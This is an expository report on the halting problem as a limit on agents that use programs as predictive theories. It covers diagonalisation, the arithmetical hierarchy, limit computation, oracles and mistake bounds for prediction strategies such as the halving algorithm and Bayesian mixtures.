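# The Halting Problem as a Limit on Computable Prediction and Decision-Making

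## Programs, halting and prediction

The halting problem is to determine, from a computer program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop with an output or run forever. No program can solve it for every program and input. This goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's work in 1936 and is one of the founding results of computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what mechanical procedures can do. The result also limits any agent that uses programs as theories of what it will observe.

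Suppose an agent has seen a sequence of twenty-six zeros, and its theory of the sequence is a program that takes a position and computes the value there. The agent enters 27 and waits, but after a minute there is still no output. The program may be one step away from producing a 0, or it may run forever, and everything the agent has seen of the run so far fits both. The theory has not been wrong, but the agent still has no prediction for the 27th value, which is about to arrive.

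### Programs and the machine that runs them all

In this report, a program is a finite set of instructions that takes an input and either halts, meaning it stops after finitely many steps with an output, or runs forever. A program is called total if it halts on every input and partial if it may fail to halt on some.

Turing (1936) made the idea of a finite set of instructions precise in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, asked for a mechanical test of whether a formula of logic is provable.) A Turing machine works on an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal conditions. The condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves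 one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing argued that such machines can do any calculation a person can do by following rules, because a person calculating this way takes in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind.

Turing's first example machine has four conditions. It prints 0 and moves right in the first, moves right in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right and returns to the first condition in the fourth. It therefore prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on every other square. Turing then wrote the machine's table of instructions in a standard alphabet of seven characters and replaced each character with a digit, which gave a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. Every program has such a number, so one program can be the input of another.

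A universal machine is a single machine that starts with the description of some other machine on its tape and computes the same sequence as that machine. It keeps a full record of the simulated machine's situation, meaning the symbols on its tape, the square it is scanning and its condition. It searches the description for the instruction that fits this situation, writes out the updated record, prints any digit the simulated machine would have printed, and repeats the process. An agent with a universal machine can therefore store its theories as text and run any of them without new equipment. Running a theory this way gives the agent no more than the original program would, so if that program never halts on input 27, the simulation never halts either.

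### Running many programs in turns

An agent with several candidate theories should not run them one after the other, because it would never get past the first program that failed to halt.

The standard remedy is dovetailing, which means running the programs in turns, one step at a time. In stage 1 the agent runs one step of the first program. In stage 2 it runs another step of the first program and one step of the second, in stage 3 one step of each of the first three, and so on down a list that may be infinite. By the end of stage *k* the *i*-th program has had *k* − *i* + 1 steps (for *i* up to *k*), so a program in place *i* that needs *t* steps halts in stage *i* + *t* − 1. The total number of steps through stage *k* is moderate, at *k*(*k* + 1)/2. The same method works for a list of program-input pairs, and an agent that continued forever would eventually find every pair for which the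 program halts.

Dovetailing alternates between programs so that endless runs do not block the rest, but it does not show which runs are endless. When a program halts, the agent has a finite record of the whole run, which anyone can check line by line. If a program is still running after a million steps, the agent knows only that it did not halt within those steps.

In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out an exception, which is that an observer can recognise a run that repeats itself. The machine's next move depends only on its complete current situation (tape, scanned square and condition), so if the same situation occurs twice, the machine will repeat the same steps forever. The hard cases are the runs that neither halt nor repeat. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that prints one more digit whenever it finds a new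 pair of twin primes (primes two apart, such as 11 and 13). Whether there are infinitely many such pairs is an open question. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit and then go on searching through larger and larger numbers, never in the same situation twice.

### The prediction task and four candidate programs

The agent receives values *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, one at a time, and must give its answer for position *n* before *x*ₙ arrives. A theory is a program *p* whose output *p*(*n*) on input *n* is its prediction for position *n*.

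This is close to Turing's set-up, in which machines take no input and print the digits of a sequence in order. Such a machine can run a theory on 1, 2, 3 and so on, printing each output. Conversely, a program can take input *n*, run the machine until it has printed *n* digits, and return the last. The two forms are interchangeable for total programs but not for others, because a program that fails to halt on input 27 may still halt on input 28, while a printing machine that gets stuck on its 27th digit never prints a 28th.

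Four programs will serve as the candidates throughout.

| Program | Instructions | Positions 1 to 26 | Position 27 | Total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Output 0 at every position | 0 each time | 0 | Yes |
| B | Output 1 at odd positions, 0 at even ones | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 | Yes |
| C | Output 0 up to position 26; from position 27 on, loop forever | 0 each time | No output | No |
| D | Apply the Collatz rule to the position until the result is 1, then output 0 | 0 each time | 0, after 111 steps | Unknown |

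B is Turing's first example with the two digits swapped. The Collatz rule in D halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 12, the rule gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so D applies it nine times and then outputs 0.

The agent now observes its twenty-six zeros. The first zero rules out B, which outputs 1 at position 1. A, C and D output 0 at all twenty-six positions, so all three fit the data perfectly and the observations don't favour one over another.

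The programs differ at position 27, though the agent cannot easily tell how. On the first twenty-six inputs, D never needs more than 23 applications of the rule. On input 27 it needs 111, and the numbers reach 9232 before falling to 1. If the agent has time for fifty steps of each program between one value and the next, then by the deadline A has produced a 0 and C and D have produced nothing. The 27th value is another 0, which agrees with A and does not contradict C or D, since neither made a prediction. D needs only 18 steps at position 28 and is in time, but it needs 106 at position 31 and is late again. C will never produce another output and D is only late, but at positions 27 and 31 the agent has nothing from either before the deadline.

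With more time and a dovetailing procedure, the agent could tell them apart at position 27. If it lists the programs in the order A, B, C, D, counts one application of the Collatz rule as one step, and counts A and B as taking one step each, then A halts in stage 1, B in stage 2 and D in stage 114. An agent that stopped after stage 113 would have seen no difference between C and D.

An agent can ordinarily reject a bad theory when observations contradict it. If a theory produces no output, no amount of data can contradict it, and how the agent should treat it while waiting is a separate question of theory choice. In C's case, the agent can detect a plain loop by observing the machine in the same state twice, and it can also read the instruction to loop in the program's text. But a small change rules out the first method, because if C counts upwards forever from position 27, no state ever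 recurs.

### Whether program D always answers

Neither route has worked for D so far. D is total exactly if the Collatz conjecture is true, that is, if the rule leads from every positive whole number to 1. The conjecture is open, so nobody knows whether D is total. In February 2026, Angeltveit (2026) wrote in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture* that a proof appears to be out of reach with current techniques. On 1 December 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested on the social network Mathstodon that Collatz is perhaps the hardest of the widely known open conjectures that are simple to explain.

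If the conjecture is true, D outputs 0 at every position, just as A does, and an agent could tell the two programs apart only by how long it has to wait for their outputs. If the conjecture is false, D produces no output at some position. D cannot output anything other than 0 in either case, so the open question is whether D halts at every position.

If it does fail at some position, it could fail in two ways, which correspond to the two kinds of endless run. The numbers might enter a cycle that does not contain 1. Some number would then come up twice, and an observer could conclude that D will never halt there, but only after a very long run, since any such cycle has at least 355,504,839,929 terms. Or the numbers might grow without bound and never repeat. In that case only a mathematical proof about that starting number could reveal the failure, because watching the run never would.

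Angeltveit reports that Barina has verified by computer that every number below 2⁷¹, roughly 2.36 × 10²¹, reaches 1. For an agent that receives one value per second, D is therefore certain to halt at every position it will meet in the next 75 trillion years or so. The doubt about whether D is total doesn't matter in practice for such an agent, although D's slowness might. D is a useful example because its instructions are so short and the question about them is so hard. Most programs that an agent might consider as theories have not been checked in this way.

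Checking of this kind can never be completed, because there are infinitely many numbers to check. Angeltveit's improved algorithm takes slightly less than twice as long each time the range doubles, but the range can always be doubled again. Running a program therefore falls short in a second way. Each halt settles the question for only one input, so no finite number of halts can establish totality, which is a claim about all inputs. Partial theorems leave the same gap. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, carries a theorem by Lech Mazur from September 2026 on how quickly many numbers reach 1. Below any sufficiently large bound, at least a fixed positive share of the numbers *n* do so within 10.46 ln(*n*) steps. The number 27 takes longer than the roughly 34 steps this formula would allow. D is therefore fast at that share of positions, but it could still fail at others.

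### What Turing proved

Someone may yet settle the question of D with a clever argument about the Collatz rule. The 1936 result, however, concerns a single method that would work for all programs. Its modern form is that no program can take an arbitrary program and an arbitrary input and always halt with the correct answer to whether that program halts on that input. Extra time or memory does not help, because the theorem already allows the tester unlimited amounts of both, provided it eventually halts.

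The theorem rules out a program that decides halting correctly for every program and input, but it does not make the behaviour of any particular program unknowable. It is easy to see that A, for example, is total. For any single program and input, either a program that always outputs "halts" or one that always outputs "does not halt" gives the correct answer.

Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing without qualification, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper. The familiar statement appears in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing proved that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will go on printing digits forever, and that none can determine whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. The second question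 is nearly the same as the halting problem, because if a program prints a special symbol only when it is about to halt, a test for the symbol is also a test for halting. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, which seems right.

Turing's own versions of the problem arguably fit an agent whose theories are programs better than the modern version does. Whether a machine will print digits forever corresponds to whether a theory will keep yielding predictions, which the agent would like to know before relying on it. Hamkins and Nenu also discuss a narrower question, whether a machine that has already run for some time *t* will ever print another digit. The agent faces this question at position 27, when a theory that has worked twenty-six times now gives nothing. Hamkins and Nenu show that this question is exactly as hard as the halting problem,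 in the sense that a method for either would yield a method for the other. So there is no general method for answering it either, and the proof is constructive because it shows how to take any proposed test and build a program that the test gets wrong.

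## Why all programs can be listed but the ones that always answer cannot

The easiest way to build such a program is to start from a list of all programs, which is not hard to make. Every program is a finite text in a fixed alphabet, so one can write out all strings of one character, then all strings of two, then of three, in alphabetical order within each length, and strike out every string that breaks the grammar of the programming language. The grammar check always finishes, so the procedure never gets stuck. Turing's seven-character alphabet has 7ᵏ strings of length *k*, so only finitely many strings come before any given program. Turing's first example machine is 47 characters long, and about 8.7 × 10³⁸ shorter strings come before it, most of them gibberish.

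The programs on this list are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, and *p*ₙ(*x*) is the output of the *n*-th program on input *x*, if it has one. The list is effective, because a program can find the *n*-th entry for any *n* by counting. A, B, C and D each appear on it infinitely often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that one can pad any program with instructions that add a number and then subtract it, which changes the text but not the function it computes.

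This list contains every theory an agent could use, but it also contains every program that, like C, fails to answer on some input. The agent would prefer an effective list of only the total programs.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose there were such a list, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, with every total computable function on it and nothing else. For a list of total functions, "effective" means that one program can take any *n* and *x* and always halt with the value *f*ₙ(*x*). The list might begin like this:

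| Function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁: program A, always 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *f*₂: program B, 1 at odd positions, 0 at even ones | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *f*₃: the square of the position | 1 | 4 | **9** | 16 | 25 |
| *f*₄: the position plus 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | **9** | 10 |
| *f*₅: 2 to the power of the position | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **32** |
| *g*: the diagonal value plus 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 |

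The last row follows the rule *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. To compute *g*(4), a program finds the fourth function on the list, runs it on 4, gets 9 and adds 1. None of this can run forever, because every function on the list is total. So *g* is also a total computable function and must be on the list, say in place *k*. Then *g*(*k*) equals *f*ₖ(*k*), because *g* is *f*ₖ, and it also equals *f*ₖ(*k*) + 1, by the rule for *g*. No number equals itself plus one, so no such list exists.

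Although *g* agrees with *f*₂ and *f*₃ at position 1, it differs from *f*₂ at position 2 and from *f*₃ at position 3, and one difference is enough to make two functions distinct. Adding *g* to the list doesn't complete it, because the longer list has its own diagonal and therefore another missing function. If the functions can take only the values 0 and 1, we swap 0 and 1 on the diagonal instead of adding 1. A similar argument shows that every computable predictor can be made to fail.

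There are few enough total functions to list, since crossing the partial programs off a list of all programs would leave only the total ones. That list exists as a mathematical object, but no program can do the crossing out. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the result in terms of emulation: no total computable function can emulate all the others. Programs can list many narrower families of total functions, and an agent that keeps to one of these families always gets an answer, but each such list leaves out some total function.

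Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey of formal learning theory, point out that for every effective list of total functions, some computable function eventually bounds each one from above. Let *b*(*n*) be the largest of the values *f*₁(*n*) to *f*ₙ(*n*), which in the table gives 0, 0, 9, 16, 32. The function *b* + 1 is total and computable, but it is not on the list, because it is larger than each *f*ᵢ at every position from *i* onward.

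Zeugmann and Zilles also show that some families of functions that look very easy to handle have no effective list. They call a function self-describing if its first value is the number of a program that computes it. An agent can therefore find a correct theory of such a function from its first observation. Yet deleting the first value of each function in an effective list of the self-describing functions would produce an effective list of all the total computable functions, which cannot exist.

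### Why the list of all programs survives

The same move fails against *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on. Let *d*(*n*) = *p*ₙ(*n*) + 1. A program can follow this instruction, so *d* is on the list, say as *p*ⱼ. Then *d*(*j*) should equal *p*ⱼ(*j*) + 1, which is *d*(*j*) + 1.

That equation was a contradiction for total functions, but here it shows only that *d*(*j*) has no value. Given the input *j*, the program looks up the *j*-th program, which is its own text, and starts running it on *j*. That copy does the same, and so on forever, so no copy ever adds its 1. *More on the Diagonal* (2013), a post on the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, treats an endless run as the value ∞, so the equation becomes ∞ = ∞ + 1, which is not a contradiction.

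In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, Kleene (1981) recalls meeting this obstacle in the early 1930s. His teacher at Princeton, Alonzo Church, had proposed that a formal class of functions contained every function that can be calculated by following rules. Kleene tried to refute this by diagonalising out of the class, but saw that no mechanical procedure could carry out the diagonalisation and became "overnight a supporter of the thesis".

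No total program can repair *d* by filling its gaps with a default value. Suppose a total program *h* agreed with *d* wherever *d* has a value. Then *h* is on the list, say in place *k*, and because it is total, it halts on input *k*. So *d*(*k*) has a value, namely *h*(*k*) + 1, which differs from *h*(*k*) and contradicts the assumption that *h* agrees with *d*.

### From the missing list to the halting problem

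There can't be a halting test, because it would make this repair possible. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. Then every program *p*ₙ would have a patched version that, on input *x*, first uses H to check whether *p*ₙ halts on *x*. The patched version outputs 0 if *p*ₙ does not halt, and otherwise runs *p*ₙ on *x* and outputs the result.

Patching C gives a program that, like A, outputs 0 at position 27 and every later position. Patching D gives one that outputs 0 at every position, whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true. Patching a total program does not change the function it computes. The patched programs would therefore form an effective list of total functions that includes every total computable function, which the diagonal argument rules out. Every other step of the construction is routine, so H cannot exist. *More on the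 Diagonal* derives the undecidability of halting in this way.

The patched functions exist whether or not H does. We can define a function whose value at *n* is *p*ₙ(*n*) + 1 if *p*ₙ halts on *n*, and 1 if it does not. This function has a definite value at every *n*, but no program computes it.

The proof that Hamkins and Nenu describe as the common modern one directly constructs, for any given halting test, a program that the test gets wrong. Let T be any program that takes a program and an input and always answers "halts" or "does not halt". Let *q* be the program that takes a program *p* and uses T to test whether *p* halts when given its own text as input. If T answers "halts", *q* loops forever, and if T answers "does not halt", *q* halts. When *q* is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what T answers about that run, so T's answer is wrong.

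Suppose T runs the program for a million steps and answers "does not halt" if it is still running. When *q* runs on its own text, it first carries out T's million-step simulation, which takes *q* at least a million steps. The simulated *q* is therefore still running when T reaches its limit, so T answers "does not halt", and *q* then halts. A limit of a billion steps would fail in the same way. If T instead gave no answer in this case, *q* would wait forever for one, and T would have failed to report a run that never halts.

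### Halting on one input and halting on every input

Turing's 1936 proof used a different argument. Suppose a program could tell which machines go on printing digits forever. We could then list only those machines and flip the nth digit of the nth machine's output, for every n, between 0 and 1. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet no machine on the list would print it, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that no program can decide which programs are total, because we could use it to remove all the others from the list of programs.

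Totality is at least as hard to decide as halting. Given a program *p* and an input *x*, we can write a new program that ignores its own input and runs *p* on *x*. The new program halts on every input if *p* halts on *x*, and on no input otherwise, so a test for totality would also be a test for halting. Hamkins and Nenu note that because totality is strictly harder than halting, Turing proved the weaker theorem by proving the harder problem undecidable. Turing assumed more than his argument required, though, because the diagonal uses only the *n*-th digit of the *n*-th machine, and a test of whether a machine prints at least *n* digits is equivalent to a test for halting.

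The arithmetical hierarchy makes "harder" exact. Kleene says he introduced it in 1943 and the logician Andrzej Mostowski arrived at it independently in 1947. It ranks a problem by how many alternating quantifiers one must put in front of a finite check that a program can do, such as whether *p* halts on *x* within *t* steps, to state the problem. In the notation of *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a problem is Σₙ if its definition has *n* alternating quantifiers beginning with "there is", and Πₙ if they begin with "for every". A problem is Δₙ if it can be written in both forms.

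| Question | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does *p* halt on *x*? | There is a time by which *p* has halted on *x* | Σ₁-complete |
| Does *p* run forever on *x*? | For every time, *p* has not yet halted on *x* | Π₁-complete |
| Is *p* total? | For every input there is a time by which *p* has halted on it | Π₂-complete |
| Does *p* fail somewhere? | There is an input on which, for every time, *p* has not yet halted | Σ₂-complete |

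A problem is "complete" if every problem of the same form can be translated mechanically into it. For halting, the form is "is there a *t* that passes this check?" Any such question can be translated into a program that tries *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts at the first success. The program halts exactly if the answer is yes.

Any question of the form "is there, for every *n*, a *t* that passes this check?" can be turned into a question about totality. A program that, on input *n*, searches for a suitable *t* and halts when it finds one is total exactly if the answer is yes. For example, a program that searches for a pair of twin primes above *n* is total exactly if there are infinitely many twin primes. Hamkins and Nenu give essentially this reduction, with machines that print one more digit after each successful search.

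Totality cannot be defined with only one quantifier. Kleene showed that each form in the hierarchy defines some problems that cannot be defined with fewer quantifiers, or by the opposite form with the same number. Every Π₂ problem can be translated into a question about totality, so if one quantifier were enough to define totality, one would be enough for every Π₂ problem, which contradicts Kleene's result.

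### Guessing until the answer is right

Although halting is undecidable, an agent can answer each halting question in a way that is eventually right and stays right. The agent runs *p* on *x* and answers "does not halt" for as long as the run continues. If the run stops, the agent switches to "halts" and keeps that answer. Its answer about D at position 27 is wrong until step 111 and right from then on. Its answer about C at position 27 is right from the start, although the agent never gets any sign that this answer is final.

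Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, and Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, worked out this weaker kind of decision in back-to-back papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold's definition allows an endless sequence of guesses and counts a problem as solved in the limit if, from some finite point on, every guess is the same correct answer. Such problems are limit computable. Putnam thought of the procedure as one that may change its answer finitely many times, and stressed that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

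Putnam also counted how many times an agent may have to change its answer. For halting, one change is enough. For whether *p* halts on *x* but not on *y*, the agent may need two, from "no" to "yes" when the run on *x* stops and back to "no" if the run on *y* stops later. Some problems have no obvious limit. To track whether an even number of the first *n* programs halt on input 1, an agent may have to change its answer as many as *n* times.

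Limit computation is weaker than a search because, as Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) observe in *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy*, it gives no signal when it has succeeded, whereas a successful search halts. Sterkenburg adds that when the answer is a number, such as a probability, the next approximation may be worse than the current one. Leike and Hutter compare limit computation to an "anytime algorithm", which an agent can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. That suits an agent with deadlines, provided it can tolerate not knowing how good the answer is.

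Totality is not limit computable. The obvious procedure is to run *p* on 1, 2, 3 and so on, guessing "total" whenever it halts on the next input and "not total" during the wait. If *p* is total and makes the agent wait each time, these guesses alternate forever. A variant of the program *q* shows that every procedure fails for some program. This variant relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text.

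Let G be any program that takes a program and a stage number and always returns a guess, "total" or "not total". We can build a program *r* that, on input *n*, computes G's guesses about *r* itself at stages *n*, *n* + 1, *n* + 2 and so on, and halts at the first "not total". If the guesses settle on "total" from some stage *s* onward, *r* never halts on input *s*, so *r* is not total and G is wrong. If they settle on "not total", *r* reaches such a guess from every starting stage, so *r* is total and G is wrong again. Otherwise, the guesses never settle.

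### What a halting oracle would add

In 1939 Turing introduced the oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer. With an oracle for halting, the agent could find out at once that C does not halt on 27, and drop C. It could also check whether D halts at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. A single "no" would prove that D is partial, but if every answer were "yes", the checking would never end.

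The oracle cannot tell the agent whether a search for an input on which *p* does not halt will ever end, because the search needs the oracle at every step and the oracle answers only questions about ordinary programs. If it could, that one answer would replace the infinitely many questions and tell the agent whether *p* is total.

A halting test that was itself a program would be more useful here than the oracle, because the search could use it as a subroutine and still be an ordinary program that the test applies to. Hamkins and Nenu explain that Turing used this step in 1936. If a program could decide every question of the form "there is", it could also decide those with two quantifiers, then three, and so on for any number. Turing had already shown that a two-quantifier problem is undecidable, so no such program exists.

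No less obvious use of the oracle can decide totality either. This follows from Putnam's main theorem, which states that the limit computable problems are exactly the Δ₂ problems, which are also exactly the ones that a program with a halting oracle can decide. The argument needs only the fact that every problem decidable with the oracle is limit computable, which has a short proof. At stage *s*, we run the procedure that uses the oracle but replace the oracle's answers with guesses, treating a program as halting if it halts within *s* steps. The original procedure consults the oracle only finitely many times before it answers, so from some stage on all the relevant guesses are right, and so is the result. If a halting oracle could decide totality, totality would therefore be limit computable, but the program *r* shows that it is not.

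By the same diagonal argument, a halting oracle cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use it. According to Hamkins and Nenu, deciding whether a program always answers (totality) is exactly as hard as this second halting problem. A stronger oracle could solve the second problem, but not the halting problem for programs that use the stronger oracle, and the hierarchy continues this way without end.

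An ordinary program can still determine totality by taking two limits, one inside the other. For a fixed *n*, the agent can decide in the limit whether *p* halts on all of the first *n* inputs. As *n* grows, those limiting answers stay at "yes" if *p* is total, and change permanently to "no" once *n* reaches an input on which *p* doesn't halt. Criscuolo and colleagues proved that each additional limit reaches one level higher in the hierarchy. They also point out that an agent using one limit can always act on its latest guess, knowing it will make only finitely many mistakes, while an agent using two has no such guess because it never knows how long to wait at one value of *n* before moving to the next.

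## Prediction when the candidate theories can be listed

An agent can avoid the halting problem if it takes its theories from an effective list of total functions, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … A and B can go on such a list, C cannot, and nobody knows yet whether D can. The agent loses no accuracy by leaving D off, because A gives the same output wherever D gives one. The agent still has to find the right theory on the list without making too many errors.

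### Keeping the first theory that fits

Gold described the simplest method, identification by enumeration, in 1967. The agent predicts with the first theory on the list that agrees with all the data so far. When a prediction is wrong, the agent moves down the list to the next theory that fits.

If the true function is *f*ₙ, the agent never moves past place *n* in the list, because *f*ₙ never disagrees with the data. Each error eliminates at least one earlier theory, so the agent makes at most *n* − 1 errors. This is the standard example of identification in the limit, where the agent changes its theory finitely many times and ends on a correct one.

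As with other limit computations, the agent gets no signal when it has reached the correct theory. The method also requires the theories to be total, because checking C against twenty-seven zeros would never finish.

### Following the majority

The agent can still make many errors. For example, its list might contain 1,024 theories, where theory *i*, for *i* from 1 to 1,023, outputs 1 at position *i* and 0 everywhere else, and theory 1,024 always outputs 0. The agent starts with theory 1. If the true sequence is all zeros, it wrongly predicts a 1 at position 1, switches to theory 2, wrongly predicts a 1 at position 2, and so on, making 1,023 errors in a row.

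In the early 1970s, the Latvian computer scientists Janis Barzdin and Rusins Freivalds found a much better method, now known as the halving algorithm. The agent predicts whatever most of the surviving theories predict. In the example, 1,023 of the 1,024 theories predict 0 at position 1, so the agent does too. If it also predicts 0 when the vote is tied, it makes no errors on this sequence.

The agent makes at most 10 errors, whichever of the 1,024 theories is true and whatever 0-1 valued functions they compute. Each time it is wrong, at least half of the remaining theories were also wrong and drop out, so ten errors leave only one theory, which must be the true one. No method can guarantee fewer errors for every list of 1,024 theories. Suppose the theories are the 1,024 possible patterns of ten 0s and 1s, each followed by zeros forever. Whatever method the agent uses, one of these theories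 contradicts its predictions at all of the first ten positions.

An agent cannot count votes on an infinite list, so Barzdin and Freivalds divided the list into blocks. Zeugmann and Zilles describe a version in which the blocks contain the theories numbered 0 to 4, 5 to 16, 17 to 256, 257 to 65,536 and so on. The agent follows the majority of the remaining theories in one block until every theory in it has been refuted, then moves to the next. If the true theory is number 1,000, the agent makes at most 3, 4 and 8 errors in the first three blocks and at most 15 in the fourth, or 30 in total. In general, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

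Freivalds, Barzdins and Podnieks explain in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* that a weighted vote does better still. Each theory *i* has a fixed positive weight *p*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The agent predicts the value with the most total weight behind it among the surviving theories. Every error at least halves the surviving weight, but the true theory *n* always survives, so its weight *p*ₙ is at most 2⁻ᵏ after *k* errors. The agent therefore makes at most log₂(1/*p*ₙ) errors. It can only approximate the infinite sums of weights, but with enough precision this adds at most one error. If the weights shrink only slightly faster than 1/*n*, the bound is log₂ *n* plus much smaller terms. This is close to the best possible, because on some lists every strategy makes more than log₂ *n* − 3 errors on at least one of the first *n* functions.

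The saving applies to prediction and to finding some program for the true function, but not always to naming the theory by its place on the list. Freivalds and colleagues give a list on which every total computable strategy for this last task must change its answer a number of times proportional to *n*. This is because an agent cannot always detect whether two places hold the same function. If it could, the number of changes could grow as slowly as one likes.

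Choosing at random also helps with this task. Podnieks showed in 1975 that if an agent picks each new theory at random from the survivors, in proportion to their weights, the probability that it needs only about ln *n* changes approaches 1 as *n* grows. With equal weights, it would change its theory 6.5 times on average in the all-zeros example, where Gold's method needs 1,023 changes.

### Weighing theories that give probabilities

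These methods discard a theory after a single error, which is too harsh if the data are noisy or if no theory on the list is exactly right. The alternative is a mixture, which averages the predictions of many theories. Each theory now gives a probability for the next value, and therefore also a probability *μ*ᵢ(*x*) for any finite sequence *x*. With prior weights *w*ᵢ that add up to at most 1, the mixture gives *x* the probability

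*ξ*(*x*) = *w*₁*μ*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*μ*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*μ*₃(*x*) + …

Under the mixture *ξ*, the probability that the next value is 0, given the data so far *x*, is *ξ*(*x*0)/*ξ*(*x*), where *x*0 is *x* followed by a 0. This is a weighted average of the theories' own predictions. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to *x*.

For example, suppose the list contains A, B and a theory E that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 at every position. Their weights after twenty-six zeros are as follows.

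| Theory | Prior weight | Probability of 26 zeros | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 | 0.250 | 88.6% |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.032 | 11.4% |
| Mixture | 1 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 100% |

The mixture's probability for another 0 is 0.886 × 1 + 0.114 × 0.9, or about 0.989.

To measure how well it does, Sterkenburg uses logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability *p* to the value that occurred loses −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1 costs nothing. The losses add up to −log of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence, because that probability is the product of the successive predictions. The mixture's regret relative to theory *i* is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that theory's:

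regret = −log *ξ*(*x*) + log *μ*ᵢ(*x*) = log(*μ*ᵢ(*x*)/*ξ*(*x*)).

The sum *ξ*(*x*) includes the term *w*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ(*x*), so it is at least as large as that term. The ratio is therefore at most 1/*w*ᵢ, and the regret is at most −log *w*ᵢ. In the table, A has zero loss and prior weight 1/4, so the mixture's loss is at most 2 bits. Its actual loss is −log₂ 0.282, or 1.82 bits.

The bound holds for every sequence, however long, including sequences that no theory on the list would generate. For 1,024 theories with equal weights, it is 10 bits. If one of them always gives probability 1 to the actual value, the mixture can give that value a probability of one half or less at most ten times, because each such prediction adds at least 1 bit to its loss. The halving algorithm has the same limit.

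### What few errors cost in computing time

The weighted vote makes very few errors, but it may have to consult a huge number of theories for each prediction. Podnieks (1977) proved in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* that strategies that make about log₂ *n* errors require 2 to the power 2ᶜᵐ steps for the *m*-th prediction, where *c* is a constant. With *c* = 1, that is about 4.3 billion steps for the fifth prediction, 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for the sixth and more than 10³⁰⁸ for the tenth.

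The proof counts how often a strategy looks up a value of some function on the list. A strategy that makes only 2ᵐ look-ups for its *m*-th prediction cannot consult theory 1,024 before the tenth prediction. It may make about ten errors before then and another ten while identifying the theory. Freivalds and colleagues show that about 2 log₂ *n* errors is the best such a strategy can guarantee. With 4ᵐ look-ups, the best guarantee falls to about 1.5 log₂ *n*. Reducing it to log₂ *n* plus a multiple of log log *n* requires a doubly exponential number of look-ups.

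These lower bounds apply to general methods that must work with any list and can access it only through look-ups. A particular list can be much easier. For the 1,024 patterns of ten binary digits, an agent that always predicts 0 makes at most ten errors without computing anything. Where no such shortcut exists, accepting twice as many errors is worthwhile.

### Which functions a total strategy can predict

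A list of total functions is also necessary for this kind of success. A class of functions is called predictable if some total computable strategy makes only finitely many errors on each function in it, where the number of errors need not have a common bound across the class. Barzdin proved that a class is predictable if and only if some effective list of total functions contains it. Barzdin and Freivalds added another equivalent condition, that there is a total computable function *t* such that every function in the class has a program that halts within *t*(*n*) steps at all but finitely many positions *n*.

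Gold's method, with one change, turns a list of theories into a prediction strategy. At position *n* the agent checks only the first *n* theories, and it predicts 0 if none fits the data. It therefore makes a prediction even when the data match nothing on the list, and it still makes only finitely many errors on each listed function.

The proof of the converse uses a construction from Freivalds and colleagues. Let S be a total strategy that predicts every function in the class. For any finite string of data *s*, define a function *g*ₛ that begins with the values in *s* and continues with whatever S predicts, treating each prediction as the next observation. Every *g*ₛ is total because S is, and a program can list all finite strings, so these functions form an effective list. Now take any function *f* in the class, and let *s* contain the values of *f* through the position of S's last error.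 All later predictions are right, so *g*ₛ is *f*, and *f* is on the list.

Zeugmann and Zilles give the full proof of the time-bound condition, which is also short. Given a list, let *t*(*n*) be the longest time that any of the first *n* theories takes at position *n*. Theory *i* then stays within the bound from position *i* onward. Conversely, given a bound *t*, we can build a list by going through all programs *p* and all pairs of numbers *m* and *k*. Each combination defines a function that runs *p* for at most *k* steps at positions up to *m* and for at most *t*(*x*) steps at any later position *x*, and outputs 0 if *p* has not halted by then. These functions are all total, and every function that the bound covers appears in the list for some *p*, *m* and *k*. The list also contains versions of C and D, which are harmless because they output 0 when their time runs out.

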